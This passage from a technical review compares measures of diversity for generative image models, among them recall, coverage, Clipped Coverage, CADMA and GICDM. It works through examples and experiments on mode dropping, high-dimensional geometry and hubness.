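The researchers next gave the real data ten modes in 64 dimensions, again using normal distributions, and began with a generator that matched the data perfectly. They then reduced the generator to a single mode in two ways. In sequential dropping, the modes disappeared one at a time, and both recall and coverage fell gradually. In simultaneous dropping, nine modes lost samples together while the first gained them. Coverage again fell gradually, but recall did not fall until the first mode held 90% of the generated samples, and it dropped suddenly when the other modes vanished.

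Recall behaves this way because each ball extends to the $k$th nearest generated neighbour, so it contains $k$ other generated samples however scarce they are. Suppose the generator produces 10,000 samples, at first 1,000 in each of ten modes. When the first mode holds 90% of the samples, the other nine hold about 111 each, a ninth as many as before. Each ball in those nine modes then has about nine times the volume, so a ninth as many balls still cover roughly the same region. The region disappears only when almost no samples remain.

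The balls around the real samples stay the same size, so more of them become empty as the generated samples grow scarcer. With 10,000 samples per set, $k = 5$, and ten equally common, well-separated real modes, applying the formula for expected coverage to each mode gives about 0.41 in the nine fading modes and about 0.47 overall. Coverage therefore detects the case of the scarce eights, which ideal recall cannot detect, even though coverage depends only on whether each ball contains a generated sample.

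Naeem and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits from MNIST. They used real images in place of a generator's output and increased the share of zeros. Recall did not reveal the loss of the other digits until zeros made up more than 90% of the set, whereas coverage declined steadily. The features came from a network with random weights, but the agreement with the results for normal distributions suggests that the difference comes from the measures themselves.

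In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) turned the outlier and mode-dropping tests into checks with fixed pass criteria. Salvy and colleagues ran these checks on recall and coverage. Both measures behaved as required when modes were dropped sequentially, but only coverage passed when modes were dropped simultaneously or when there was an outlier.

### Removing brain scans at random

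Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera compared the two measures in *M3-Score* (2026), using brain scans from a diffusion model. They computed features with RadioDINO, a network pretrained on radiology images, and used 500 real scans, each from a different patient, as the reference. They shuffled the generated images and deleted 20%, 40%, 60% and finally 80% of them. In the fourth of the network's twelve layers, which they had chosen beforehand for measuring coverage, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 while coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152. In all twelve layers, coverage fell at every step and recall rose overall, though not always at every step.

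Nishankar and colleagues present this as a test of mode dropping and attribute the higher recall to the larger distances between the remaining images. That mechanism is sound, but the generated set shrank during the test. Under their standard protocol it began with 500 images, so the last step left 100. They also removed images in random order rather than by mode, so those 100 were a random sample of the same model's output, which was as varied as before.

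The fall in coverage is therefore not evidence that coverage detects mode dropping. Deleting a generated image can empty a real sample's ball but can never fill one, so coverage could not have increased whichever images the researchers removed. Coverage also depends heavily on the number of generated images. With 500 real samples and $k = 5$, the formula gives a perfect generator an expected coverage of 0.97 when the tester draws 500 images and 0.60 when the tester draws 100. The formula fits these data well at 500 images, where a separate set of real scans had a coverage of 0.970.

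The rise in recall, however, is a fault, because a smaller sample from an unchanged model should not look more diverse. With a fifth as many samples, each ball must cover about five times the volume. The larger balls roughly make up for their smaller number inside the generated region, but they also extend farther past its edges. Recall began at 0.086, so over 90% of the real scans lay outside the region, and the larger balls could reach more of them.

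A better test of mode dropping would replace the deleted images with others from the remaining modes, so that the total stays the same. Simultaneous dropping does this by moving samples into the first mode, so it is stronger evidence for coverage than the brain scan results. Anyone comparing models should also use the same number of generated images for each, even when measuring coverage. Räisä and colleagues treat the number of generated samples as a setting of the measure, and one of their checks changes only that number. When Salvy and colleagues ran this check, every diversity measure failed it, including recall and coverage.

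### The remaining case for recall

Recall is about what the generator could produce, which is what Kynkäänniemi and colleagues wanted to measure, whereas coverage is about whether this particular batch of generated samples comes close enough to each real one.

Swapping the real and generated sets also turns recall into precision and vice versa, as Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) point out in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, so both use the same kind of estimate and the same scale from 0 to 1. Coverage and density don't have this symmetry, because swapping the sets in coverage gives the share of generated samples whose own balls contain a real sample, which is not density.

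The choice matters when a generator's output contracts towards the middle of the data. Park and Kim drew real samples from a standard normal distribution in 64 dimensions and generated samples from one with the same centre but variance $v$ in every coordinate. As $v$ increased from 0.2 to 1, recall rose, as it should when the generated samples become more varied. Coverage stayed at 1, because a few samples near the middle can lie in the balls around many real samples. Two real samples are typically about $\sqrt{64 \times 2} \approx 11.3$ apart, but a real sample and a generated one with $v = 0.2$ are only about $\sqrt{64 \times 1.2} \approx 8.8$ apart. When $v$ rose above 1, coverage dropped to 0, although the output was more varied than the data.

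The twelve-number example also shows this weakness. If the generator produced the number 1 six times, every generated ball would have radius zero and recall would fall from 0.50 to 1/6. Coverage would still be 0.50, because 1 lies inside or on the edge of the balls around 0, 1 and 2.

Park and Kim found a similar disagreement for ADM on ImageNet. Guidance, which steers the model with a classifier, makes its pictures easier to recognise but less varied. The table compares ADM without guidance, ADM with guidance and BigGAN.

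| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 4.95 | 0.681 | 0.688 | 1.52 | 0.876 |
| ADM with guidance | 4.58 | 0.818 | 0.606 | 2.07 | 0.956 |
| BigGAN | 8.12 | 0.874 | 0.403 | 2.48 | 0.945 |

Guidance reduced recall, as expected, but increased coverage by 0.08. When Park and Kim varied the strength of guidance from 0.5 to 10, recall fell as precision rose, whereas coverage showed no clear relationship with the setting. Nobody knows the true diversity of these models, so the evidence depends on the established finding that guidance reduces diversity. Still, it is hard to defend a measure of diversity that rises after developers make a change that sacrifices diversity.

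Coverage also depends on fidelity, which is probably part of the explanation. Images far from the real data fall inside no real balls, and guidance produces fewer of them. To isolate this effect, suppose the modes are separate again and a generator covers every real mode in the right proportions but places half its samples in modes that do not exist in the data. With 1,000 samples in each set and $k = 5$, the formula gives an expected coverage of about 0.87, compared with 0.97 if all the samples were in real modes. In the planar test by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, recall stayed at 1 when the generator added invented modes in this way.

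Coverage does respond to some forms of contraction. Naeem and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images into short codes and decodes them, on MNIST. When they restricted its random inputs to small values, coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291 while density barely changed, from 0.208 to 0.205. In their StyleGAN experiment, coverage and recall increased as they relaxed truncation.

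Coverage has better experimental support than recall for detecting missing or neglected modes, especially when the output contains bad samples. Recall is still needed when the concern is truncation, guidance or another change that draws the output inwards. BigGAN, for example, has a high coverage of 0.945 but a recall of only 0.403, which is a reason to check whether its images crowd into the middle of the data. If recall rises but coverage does not, the cause may be stray samples or a smaller generated set, and both are worth checking for before concluding that the model has become more diverse.

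## Does it matter how many generated samples fall in a covered region?

Coverage checks whether each real sample has at least one generated sample inside its ball. Suppose the generator in the twelve-number example now produces one sample in the right-hand mode. The real samples are still 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the generated ones are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8 and 11. With $k = 1$, every real ball has radius 1. The balls around 10, 11 and 12 all contain the generated 11, and the other three contain at least two generated samples each, so coverage is 1. Recall is also 1, because the ball around the generated 11 reaches back to 1.8 and so contains all three real samples in the right-hand mode. Both scores are perfect even though that mode holds half of the real samples and only one of the six generated ones.

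With larger samples, some balls around real samples in an underrepresented mode contain no generated samples, which is why coverage fell gradually in the mode-dropping tests by Naeem and colleagues. But coverage falls too slowly to measure proportion. With $k = 5$, a mode that the generator produces at half its proper rate still has an expected coverage of 0.87.

When the modes are separate, a measure of proportion should return the overlap of the two distributions. To calculate the overlap, we take the smaller of the real share and the generated share in each mode and add up the results. In the example, the left-hand mode holds 1/2 of the real samples and 5/6 of the generated ones, and the right-hand mode holds 1/2 and 1/6, so the overlap is 1/2 + 1/6, or about 0.67.

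### Precision-recall curves

Sajjadi and colleagues built relative probability into precision and recall before anyone proposed the measures based on balls. They suppose that the data distribution $P$ and the model distribution $Q$ share a common component $\mu$. The model has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if we can write

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q,$$

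where $\nu_P$ is the part of the data that the model misses and $\nu_Q$ is the part of its output that does not belong. Different choices of $\mu$ give different pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$, and the best of these pairs form a curve. For a finite set of outcomes $\omega$, Sajjadi and colleagues proved that we can trace the curve by varying a number $\lambda > 0$ in

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_\omega \min\big(\lambda P(\omega), Q(\omega)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \sum_\omega \min\big(P(\omega), Q(\omega)/\lambda\big).$$

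Treating the two modes of the example as two outcomes gives these points:

| $\lambda$ | Precision $\alpha$ | Recall $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5/3 | 1 | 0.60 |

The first row means that the output contains a faithful copy of the whole data distribution, but that copy makes up only a third of the output because the right-hand mode has too little probability for a larger one. The last row means that the whole output would fit inside the data distribution if scaled down to 60%. At $\lambda = 1$, precision and recall both equal the overlap, which is 1 minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under $P$ and $Q$.

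The curve also shows when a generator produces too few eights. If eights make up a tenth of the data but a thousandth of the output, the maximum precision and recall are both 1. At full recall, however, precision is only 0.01, because the generator produces eights at a hundredth of their rate in the data.

Sajjadi and colleagues needed a finite list of outcomes to compare sets of images, so they computed Inception features, grouped the pooled real and generated images into 20 clusters, and treated each cluster as one outcome. Because the clustering starts from random choices, they repeated it several times and averaged the precision-recall curves. In one test, the real set contained five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and photographs from one to ten classes were used as the generated set. Recall rose until all five classes were present, and then precision fell as other classes were added. FID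 was similar for four and six classes, but the curves were clearly different.

Another pair of MNIST models had equal FIDs, but one drew good versions of some digits and the other drew poor versions of all ten. Their curves crossed at a recall of about 0.6. The first model had higher precision below that level, and the second had higher precision above it. Curves can therefore show that the better model depends on how much variety the user needs.

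Twenty clusters are a coarse description of a face collection, which may be one reason why this method gave nearly perfect ratings to a StyleGAN set-up with mostly broken faces in the comparison by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, estimate the curve without clusters. Their theory, an earlier version of which appeared in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (2024), starts from an equivalent definition based on classifiers that try to tell real samples from generated ones:

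$$\alpha(\lambda) = \min_f \big\{\lambda \Pr(f \text{ labels a real sample generated}) + \Pr(f \text{ labels a generated sample real})\big\}.$$

If the two distributions hardly overlap, some classifier makes few errors of either kind, so $\alpha$ is small. If they are identical, no classifier does better than one that gives every sample the same label, so $\alpha(1) = 1$.

Nobody can search through all classifiers, so Sykes and colleagues use a family of simple rules. For each point, they find its $k$ nearest neighbours in the pooled set, count how many are real and how many are generated, and compare the ratio with a threshold. They build the rules from half of the samples and count the errors on the other half. They prove that the expected value of this estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, provided that $k$ grows too, but more slowly. Without the split, one end of the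 curve equals coverage and the other equals its counterpart for precision. The middle of the curve describes how well the proportions agree.

They tested the method on normal distributions in 64 dimensions, with 10,000 points in each set and these weights for four modes:

| Mode | Share of real data | Share of generated data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 |

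The generator reached modes that hold 80% of the data, but it produced the largest mode at a sixth of the proper rate, and the overlap was only 0.3. The curves based on pooled neighbours and on coverage's balls came very close to the correct curve. The curve based on recall's balls was too high and did not reflect the wrong proportions. These modes were well separated, however, and Sykes and colleagues named no clear winner on StyleGAN faces, where they had no correct curve for comparison.

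They also argue that the end values are poor targets in principle, since a trace of normally distributed noise can push both to 1. If the data were white noise and the model produced only slightly noisy copies of one photograph of a dog, ideal precision and recall would both be perfect, even though the photograph looks nothing like typical white noise. The end values also depend on the far tails of the distributions, where a finite sample has almost no points.

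The curve is not a single number, so Sajjadi and colleagues summarised it with two F-scores, each the highest weighted average of precision and recall along the curve. Sykes and colleagues point out that these scores are not very sensitive to wrong proportions. In the twelve-number example, the F-score that favours recall is 0.97, because it is taken at the point with recall 1 and gives little weight to the precision of 0.33. Sykes and colleagues suggest reporting the point that divides the area under the curve in half, which is more sensitive to modes with the wrong weights.

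### Requiring several samples in each ball

A simpler remedy keeps the balls around the real samples and raises the number of generated samples that each must contain. Cheema and Urner (2023), in *Precision Recall Cover*, proposed this partly because they thought the clustering step left too much room for arbitrary choices. Write $n_k(\phi_r)$ for the number of generated samples in the ball that reaches the $k$th real neighbour of $\phi_r$. Their recall measure, which later papers call Recall Cover, is

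$$\text{Recall Cover} = \frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r} \mathbf{1}\big[n_k(\phi_r) \ge m\big].$$

With $m = 1$, Recall Cover is the same as coverage. In the example with $k = 2$ and $m = 2$, each of the three balls on the left contains five generated samples and each ball on the right contains one, so Recall Cover is 0.50.

The usual setting is $m = 3$ and $k = 9$, so a ball passes if it holds at least a third as many generated samples as real neighbours. If $m$ and $k$ grow in this ratio, but more slowly than the number of samples, the measure approaches the share of real data in places where the generated density is at least a third of the real density. In that limit, all eights would still count as covered if the generator produced them at half the proper rate, but none would if it produced them at a tenth of that rate. With $m$ fixed at 3, chance variation in such small counts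 blurs the threshold, however many samples there are.

Cheema and Urner also proved guarantees for finite samples, which recall and coverage had lacked. If the counts are large enough, the method will with high probability detect every ball that holds more than a chosen fraction of the other distribution's probability. But the required counts are far from practical. With 50,000 samples of 2,048 Inception features each, a ball would have to contain more than 212,000 samples to meet their condition. The theorem shows that the definition is sound, but it does not justify a threshold of three.

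### Capping the count

Salvy and colleagues replaced the pass mark with partial credit. Their Clipped Coverage begins with

$$\frac{1}{|\Phi_r|}\sum_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r}\min\left(\frac{n_k(\phi_r)}{k},\, 1\right).$$

Each ball contains $k$ real neighbours, so a real sample gets full credit when its ball contains at least $k$ generated samples. Credit is capped at 1 so that a surplus in one mode can't make up for a shortage in another. In the example with $k = 2$, the three real samples on the left receive 1 each and the three on the right receive 0.5 each, for an average of 0.75. With $k = 1$ there is no partial credit, so the result would be the same as coverage.

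This average does not reach 1 even for a perfect generator. By chance, some balls contain fewer than $k$ generated samples, and the cap prevents the surplus in other balls from making up the difference. Salvy and colleagues derived a formula for the expected value when both sets come from the same distribution. For large, equal sets and $k = 5$, the expected value is 0.75. If half of the generated samples are bad ones that fall outside every real ball, it drops to 0.47, which is more than half of 0.75.

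They calibrate the score by inverting this relationship. They compute the expected average for every possible number of good samples, then report the proportion of good samples whose expected average matches the observed one. An observed average of 0.75 becomes 1, and 0.47 becomes 0.5. The correction needs a reasonably large sample. With six samples in each set and $k = 2$, a perfect generator has an expected average of only 0.70, so the 0.75 in the example would become 1.

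The next table shows how much a single mode contributes to each measure when the generator samples it too rarely. The values follow from the same counting argument as the formula for expected coverage. They assume separate modes, large samples and a generator that reproduces the mode correctly apart from its frequency.

| Rate relative to the data | Coverage ($k=5$) | Recall Cover ($k=9$, $m=3$) | Clipped Coverage before calibration ($k=5$) |
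|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 1/3 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 1/9 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

When the real data has ten equally common modes and 90% of the generated samples fall in one of them, calibrated Clipped Coverage is 0.20, the same as the overlap, while expected coverage is still 0.47.

To check the calibration, Salvy and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into a real set and a stand-in for generated data, each with 2,500 photographs per class, then replaced more and more of the second set with images of pure noise. Of the coverage measures they tried, only Clipped Coverage fell linearly. When they repeated the experiment on ten subsets of ImageNet with 50,000 images per set, the scores varied by less than 0.01 between subsets. This confirms that the correction works on real features, but the measure was almost bound to pass this test. Its formula assumes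 that bad samples land outside every real ball, which is true of noise images but may not be true of a generator's less obvious mistakes.

The companion measure, Clipped Density, repairs the inflated densities caused by real outliers. It limits every radius to the median radius, $R_k(\phi_r)$, and limits the credit of each generated sample to 1:

$$\frac{1}{|\Phi_g|}\sum_{\phi_g \in \Phi_g}\min\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\phi_r \in \Phi_r}\mathbf{1}\big[\|\phi_g - \phi_r\| \le R_k(\phi_r)\big],\, 1\right).$$

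Salvy and colleagues divide this by the real samples' score against one another and cap the result at 1. Among thirteen generators tested on CIFAR-10, the five with the highest densities, between 1.01 and 2.47, all had a Clipped Density of 0.01 or less. PFGM++, which is related to diffusion models, had an ordinary density of 0.65 and the highest Clipped Density, 0.39. Clipped Coverage does not change the radii, because its comparison of $n_k$ with $k$ is fair only if every ball holds the same number of real samples.

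Calibration is meant to make the score interpretable on its own. A score of 0.4 corresponds to a set in which 40% of the samples are good and the rest are worthless, but it does not mean that 60% of a generator's images are broken. Salvy and colleagues obtained a Clipped Density of 0.06 and a Clipped Coverage of 0.03 for a GAN trained on chest X-rays. They argue that such values are enough to show that the model is unfit for use, without comparing it to other models.

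The score can still rise when diversity falls. On StyleGAN bedrooms, Clipped Coverage increased when the researchers strengthened truncation, which narrows the range of the output, from $\psi = 1$ to 0.7. It fell only at 0.5. They traced the increase to dense regions of the real data, where many samples went from partial to full credit, and this gain outweighed any losses elsewhere.

### Pairing each real sample with its own generated sample

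In both of these measures, one generated sample can count towards many real balls. *CADMA* (2026) removes this double counting by pairing samples. A real sample and a generated sample may form a pair if the generated one lies inside the real one's ball, and each sample may belong to at most one pair. A standard algorithm, Hopcroft–Karp, finds the largest possible number of pairs, $N_{\text{pair}}$. With $N$ real and $N$ generated samples, the main score is the capacity-aware coverage,

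$$C_{\text{cap}} = \frac{N_{\text{pair}}}{N}.$$

Two further scores describe the samples left without partners. Let $N_{\text{cov}}$ be the number of real samples whose balls contain at least one generated sample, and $M_{\text{cov}}$ the number of generated samples that lie in at least one real ball. Then

$$D_{\text{drop}} = \frac{N_{\text{cov}} - N_{\text{pair}}}{N}, \qquad D_{\text{collapse}} = \frac{M_{\text{cov}} - N_{\text{pair}}}{N}.$$

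The dropping score is the share of real samples that have generated samples nearby, but not enough for each real sample to have its own. The collapse score is the share of generated samples that are plausible but surplus.

In the example with $k = 1$, the real samples 0, 1 and 2 can each pair with one of the five generated samples near them. The generated sample at 11 can pair with only one of the real samples 10, 11 and 12. With four pairs in total, capacity-aware coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, the same as the overlap. Every real ball contains a generated sample and every generated sample lies in a real ball, so the dropping score and the collapse score are both 2/6, or 0.33. These figures use the raw radii, but limiting each radius to the average, as the method normally does, would not change them because all six radii are equal.

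The dropping score can fall when a mode disappears. Suppose the generator stops producing 11 and makes 1.5 instead, so that the right-hand mode is lost. Capacity-aware coverage falls to 0.50 and the collapse score rises to 0.50, as they should. But the dropping score falls from 0.33 to 0, because it leaves out real samples that have no generated sample nearby. *CADMA* states this in its definition and relies on the main score to account for missing regions. Because of the name "mode dropping", a reader could still think the fall to 0 means that the generator has recovered the mode.

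We can avoid the mistake by also computing the share of real samples with nothing nearby, which is $1 - C_{\text{cap}} - D_{\text{drop}}$. The table gives this share for four of the ImageNet generators in *CADMA*, each with 25,000 images. DiT-XL/2 appears at its standard guidance scale of 1.5 and at a much stronger 4.

| Model | Capacity-aware coverage | Dropping score | Share with nothing nearby | Collapse score |
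|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.492 | 0.308 | 0.200 | 0.027 |
| BigGAN | 0.461 | 0.180 | 0.359 | 0.113 |
| DiT-XL/2, standard guidance | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.127 | 0.042 |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | 0.826 | 0.035 | 0.139 | 0.145 |

BigGAN has a lower dropping score than ADM but leaves more real images with no generated image nearby. Stronger guidance cuts DiT's dropping score by more than half, while the share of such images rises slightly. It also raises capacity-aware coverage, probably for the same reason that guidance raised ordinary coverage for ADM in Park and Kim's comparison. The collapse score is the useful measure here because it more than triples, which shows that the generated images are crowding together.

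A developer can also use the pairing to find specific images. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, the surplus images included many red cars, the real images with nothing nearby included old-style aircraft and roosters, and the real images with too few partners included ostrich-like birds. These lists need some care, because there are usually many ways to form the largest number of pairs, and which images are left unpaired may depend on the choice among them. In the example, any two of 10, 11 and 12 could be left over. The three scores do not depend on that choice.

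The extra computation is minor. With 50,000 samples in each set, the calculation took 193 seconds, compared with 180 for coverage and 238 for Clipped Coverage. Finding neighbours took up nearly all of the 193 seconds.

### Tests in which the proportions shift

*CADMA* compares these measures on data with controlled proportions. The first test used a mixture of seven normal distributions. The generated set matched it at the start, and then six modes gradually lost samples to the seventh, all at the same rate, so every mode remained until the end. The reference line, which shows the overlap at each stage, fell from 1 to 1/7. The second test did the same with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the reference line fell from 1 to 1/10. Both sets in this test were real photographs, and the features came from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images.

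Capacity-aware coverage followed the line closely in both tests, and Clipped Coverage was next best. Several older measures stayed high even when most samples had left their modes. The dropping score rose, but in the Gaussian test it fell at the last step, when the six modes became empty.

Two more tests replaced valid samples with outliers. In the CIFAR-10 version, six classes counted as real data and the other four as foreign. Foreign images replaced valid ones until only two of the six classes were left, so the reference line fell from 1 to 1/3. Of the coverage measures, only capacity-aware coverage and Clipped Coverage fell in a straight line, as desired. The collapse score correctly stayed low because the foreign images were not surplus copies of real ones.

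The table gives the average distance from the reference line in each test.

| Measure | Gaussian shift | Gaussian outliers | CIFAR-10 shift | CIFAR-10 outliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADMA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| Recall Cover | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
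| Recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |

The large gap between the measures that count samples and those that only check for presence is convincing, because the calculations for separate modes predict it. The small gap between CADMA and Clipped Coverage is not convincing. The tests come from the paper that introduced CADMA, and Clipped Coverage did better in one of the four. CADMA's $k$ was set to 70 after trying different values on CIFAR-10 features, while the other measures used their recommended settings. With a small $k$, capacity-aware coverage fell short of 1 even when the two sets had the same class proportions, and the method has no calibration to correct for that. The ImageNet generators were scored with $k = 20$, so those scores can't be compared directly with the straight lines obtained with $k = 70$.

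The reference line also assumes that a measure of diversity should fall in proportion to the number of samples that move. Ideal recall, however, should stay at 1 until a mode has completely vanished. A perfect estimate of it would therefore have an average error of around 0.4 in the two shift tests, worse than the 0.206 and 0.252 of the imperfect recall in the table. The errors show how well each measure tracks the overlap, but not how well recall estimates the support, which it was designed to do.

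### The case for measuring the support separately

It is reasonable to ask whether a generator can produce eights at all, separately from how often it does. If one sample in a thousand is an eight, a user who needs a thousand eights can draw about a million samples and sort them with a classifier, but drawing more samples will not help if the generator never produces an eight. Having too few eights may also need a different repair from having none, since adjusting the sampling could correct the proportions of modes that the model already produces. The proportions of a dataset are also not always worth copying. For example, a collection of face photographs may contain few elderly people only because of where its makers found the pictures.

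Räisä and colleagues allow for both views in their checks. According to Salvy and colleagues, these checks distinguish diversity measures based on support from those based on density. In one check, the real data has five modes, which are added to the generated set one by one, followed by five invented modes, while the generated total stays at 1,000 samples. Recall passes because it stays level when the invented modes are added, while Clipped Coverage fails because it falls. Salvy and colleagues object that the fall is correct, since the real modes now receive fewer samples. Both positions are consistent, and they differ only on whether a mode with few generated samples counts as covered.

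Sykes and colleagues would reply that a finite sample gives too little information about the edges of a support to measure it well. That is a serious objection to treating recall as an exact quantity, but recall can detect a fault that measures based on counting samples miss. Suppose the generated samples are 1, 1, 1, 11, 11 and 11, from a generator that produces both modes in the right proportion but only one version of each. With $k = 1$, capacity-aware coverage is 1 and both of CADMA's other scores are 0. With $k = 2$, Clipped Coverage is 1 even before calibration, and so is Recall Cover with $m = 2$. A precision-recall curve that treats each mode as one cluster is also perfect. Recall is only 0.33, because the balls around identical samples have radius zero and contain no real samples except 1 and 11. A larger real sample would have smaller balls, and in one dimension many of them would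 then contain no generated samples. In feature spaces with many dimensions, where Park and Kim found that a few central samples can lie in the balls around most of the real data, a larger sample may not be enough to reveal the fault.

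## Why do the balls take in too much space, and do plain distances work better?

A few central samples can lie in the balls around most of the real data because volume and distance behave differently in many dimensions. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power of the dimension. Enlarging the radius by 10% increases the volume by 21% in a plane, but multiplies it by about 446 in 64 dimensions. A ball that reaches only slightly too far can therefore take in a lot of empty space.

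Drawing more samples hardly helps in high dimensions. With $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions, the distance to the $k$th neighbour shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Doubling the number of samples shortens it by 29% in a plane but by only 1% in 64 dimensions, where halving it would take $2^{64}$ times as many samples. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, which is usually much smaller than the number of features.

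Distances between samples also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Two random samples from a standard normal distribution are on average 1.8 apart in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and 11.3 apart in 64 dimensions, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. In 64 dimensions, a sample's nearest neighbour is therefore not much closer than a random sample, so a ball that just reaches the neighbour is very large.

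### A sphere inside a sphere

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed tested how such balls affect precision and recall. They spread real samples evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and generated samples over a second sphere with the same centre, then varied the second radius. The two sets of points overlap only when the radii are equal, so both measures should peak there. They did in few dimensions, but in many dimensions precision stayed high when the generated sphere was well inside the real one and fell to zero when it was just outside, while recall did the opposite.

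Pythagoras' theorem explains the difference. In many dimensions, the directions from the centre to two random samples are almost perpendicular. Two real samples at distance 1 from the centre are therefore about $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ apart, and the balls around them have roughly that radius. A generated sample at distance 0.9 from the centre is about $\sqrt{1 + 0.81} \approx 1.35$ from a real one, so it falls inside the ball. A generated sample at distance 1.1 is about 1.49 from a real one and falls outside, although it is just as close to the real sphere.

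The table gives the values that the measures approach as the dimension grows and the gap between the spheres stays fixed. All of these values should be 0.

| Measure | Balls around | Generated sphere inside | Generated sphere outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Real samples | 1 | 0 |
| Recall | Generated samples | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | Real samples | 1 | 0 |

The same geometry explains the results of Park and Kim's test in 64 dimensions, where coverage was 1 for generated samples that varied too little and 0 for samples that varied too much.

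The fault comes from having too few samples. With unlimited samples, the balls would shrink onto the sphere and the asymmetry would disappear, but the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension. When Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed increased the sample size, the asymmetry shrank in 16 dimensions but did not visibly change above 64 dimensions.

They found the same pattern in photographs from CelebA and CIFAR-10, using VGG-16 features and 10,000 images per set. In one test, they changed only the contrast of the images. Washed-out photographs with 40% of normal contrast had higher precision than unaltered ones. Overexposed photographs with double the contrast had higher recall than the washed-out ones, although both sets contained the same variety of subjects.

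### Taking the lower of two scores

Recall and coverage err in opposite directions here, so Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed proposed taking whichever is lower:

$$\text{symmetric recall} = \min(\text{recall}, \text{coverage}).$$

Symmetric precision is likewise the minimum of precision and the share of generated samples whose own balls contain a real sample. Both metrics are 0 in the limit for the spheres, whichever sphere is inside. In the contrast test, they greatly reduced but did not eliminate the gap between washed-out and overexposed images, possibly because VGG-16 does not respond equally to the two changes.

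Symmetric recall, the minimum of recall and coverage, also works in two cases where one of those metrics gives the wrong result. A stray generated sample can raise recall but not coverage, so symmetric recall stays low. Guidance raised ADM's coverage but lowered its recall, which was already the smaller of the two, so symmetric recall correctly falls. It is less suitable for detecting modes that fade gradually. In the 64-dimensional test by Naeem and colleagues, a perfect generator's coverage was 0.3 higher than its recall, so coverage would have to fall by that much before it affected symmetric recall.

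The method can fail completely when the data has more than one mode. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) drew real samples from two spheres in a 60/40 mixture, then swapped the radii and the proportions for the generated samples. One generated sphere therefore lies inside its real counterpart and the other outside. If the two pairs are far apart, recall counts all the real samples in one pair as covered and coverage counts all the real samples in the other, so symmetric recall approaches 0.4 instead of 0. In their experiment, every standard measure rose above 0 in high dimensions.

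### Samples that are neighbours of everything

Salvy and colleagues attribute these failures to hubness. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied hubness in *Hubs in Space* by counting how often each point appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always $k$, but in high-dimensional data a few points, called hubs, appear far more often, and many others, called antihubs, never appear.

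For normally distributed data, this again happens because the samples lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so the squared distance between two samples is approximately the sum of their squared distances from the centre. A sample slightly nearer the centre is therefore slightly nearer to almost every other sample, and when all distances are similar, small differences are enough to change the order of neighbours. Removing the hubs does not help, because the next most central samples become hubs instead.

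High dimension alone does not produce hubs. Samples spread evenly over a sphere have none, because no sample is more central than another. Hubs form where density varies, since a sample's neighbours tend to lie in the denser direction. But a generated sample placed inside an evenly covered sphere is close to all the real samples and acts as a hub for them.

Salvy and colleagues measured hubness in the feature spaces that researchers use to evaluate image generators. The table shows how many times more often the most popular 1% of images appeared in other images' lists of five nearest neighbours than the average image did. It also shows the share of images that appeared in no list. Without hubness, the first figure would be slightly above 2 and the second below 1%. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2.

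| Network | ImageNet: top 1% | ImageNet: in no list | Bedrooms: top 1% | Bedrooms: in no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 12.6 times | 20% | 16.6 times | 31% |
| Inception-v3 | 5.7 times | 20% | 12.9 times | 28% |
| DINOv2 | 4.4 times | 10% | 5.8 times | 13% |
| DINOv3 | 8.0 times | 20% | 9.0 times | 23% |

A generated hub can inflate coverage because it falls in many real balls. In the DINOv2 features of the bedroom photographs, one generated image fell in the balls of 64 real images, many of which did not look much like it.

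### Correcting the distances

GICDM, short for Generative Iterative Contextual Dissimilarity Measure, changes the distances before the tester computes a score. It begins with the real samples. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between real samples $i$ and $j$, $\mu_i$ the average distance from $i$ to its $K$ nearest real neighbours, and $\bar\mu$ the average of all the $\mu_i$. The method replaces each distance by

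$$d_{ij}\,\frac{\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\mu_i\,\mu_j}}$$

and repeats the step ten times, computing the averages afresh each time. Samples in dense regions have small $\mu_i$, so they move away from the others, while samples in sparse regions move closer. By the end, all the $\mu_i$ are nearly equal and the hubs have almost gone. Each real sample keeps the total factor by which its distances changed.

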